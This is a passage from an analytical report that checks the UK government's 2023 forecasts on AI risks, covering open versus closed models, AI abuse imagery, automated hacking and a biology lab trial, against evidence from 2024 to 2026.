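| Forecast in 2023 | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open models would improve | Leading open models now trail by months | Correct |
| Open models would not overtake leading commercial ones | Still behind on every measure above | Correct |
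| Digital harms would be the most likely | Abuse imagery and criminal hacking with AI on record | Probably correct |
| Crime, including abuse imagery, would become more frequent and sophisticated | Sharp rise in AI abuse videos, mostly in 2025 | Correct for abuse imagery, perhaps slightly early |
| AI would not fully automate hacking | Models still struggled with long simulated attacks in 2025 | Correct for the period |
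| Political harms would become as significant as digital ones | Little effect in the British study | Not supported so far |
| Physical supplies would still impede sophisticated attacks | Not part of the laboratory trial | Untested here |

Open models have stayed behind the leading models for much longer than the government said they would. Most of the experts consulted for Annex A also expected them to stay behind, but companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI have come closer to the leaders than those experts' worries about cost suggested. AISI found that the gap shrank for about a year and a half before January 2025, and has since widened on some tests and narrowed on others.

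Open models still trailed closed ones, but by summer 2026 anyone could download a model that matched a leading model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks. AISI describes the interval as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The interval helps only organisations that can act within a few months.

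The judgement that digital harms would come first also looks right, although these harms are easier to observe. They leave evidence that charities and companies can count, whereas police and intelligence agencies might keep a failed attempt at a biological weapon secret. The government also expected digital harms to have the highest impact. That is much harder to judge than the order in which harms appeared, because none of these sources adds up the damage from fraud, hacking and abuse imagery, or separates AI's share of it.

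The accuracy of the government's crime forecast also depends on timing. The charity found only 13 realistic AI abuse videos in 2024, and most of the growth came in 2025, at least partly after the forecast's 18-month period had ended. The forecast was arguably too early for videos, though still images were already numerous in 2024.

A correct judgement about AI hacking can quickly go out of date. The government forecast a 25 to 35% chance of fully automated hacking within 18 months. At the end of 2025, AISI still found that models had low success rates after the first stage of one simulated attack. By the summer of 2026, four closed models and one open-weight model had completed all 32 steps of a different simulated attack, according to UK AISI / CAISI.

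The biology laboratory trial gives some support to the government's view that practical skill remained a barrier. More than nine in ten novices failed to complete the core tasks, with or without a model. But practical skill was less of an obstacle to growing cells than the trial's planners had expected. They thought the task would be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without a model managed it.

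The Lords committee forecast that catastrophic risks were not likely within three years, and that period has not yet ended. None of the tests and counts described here records such a catastrophe, but even three years without one would be weak evidence about a risk the committee had already called unlikely.
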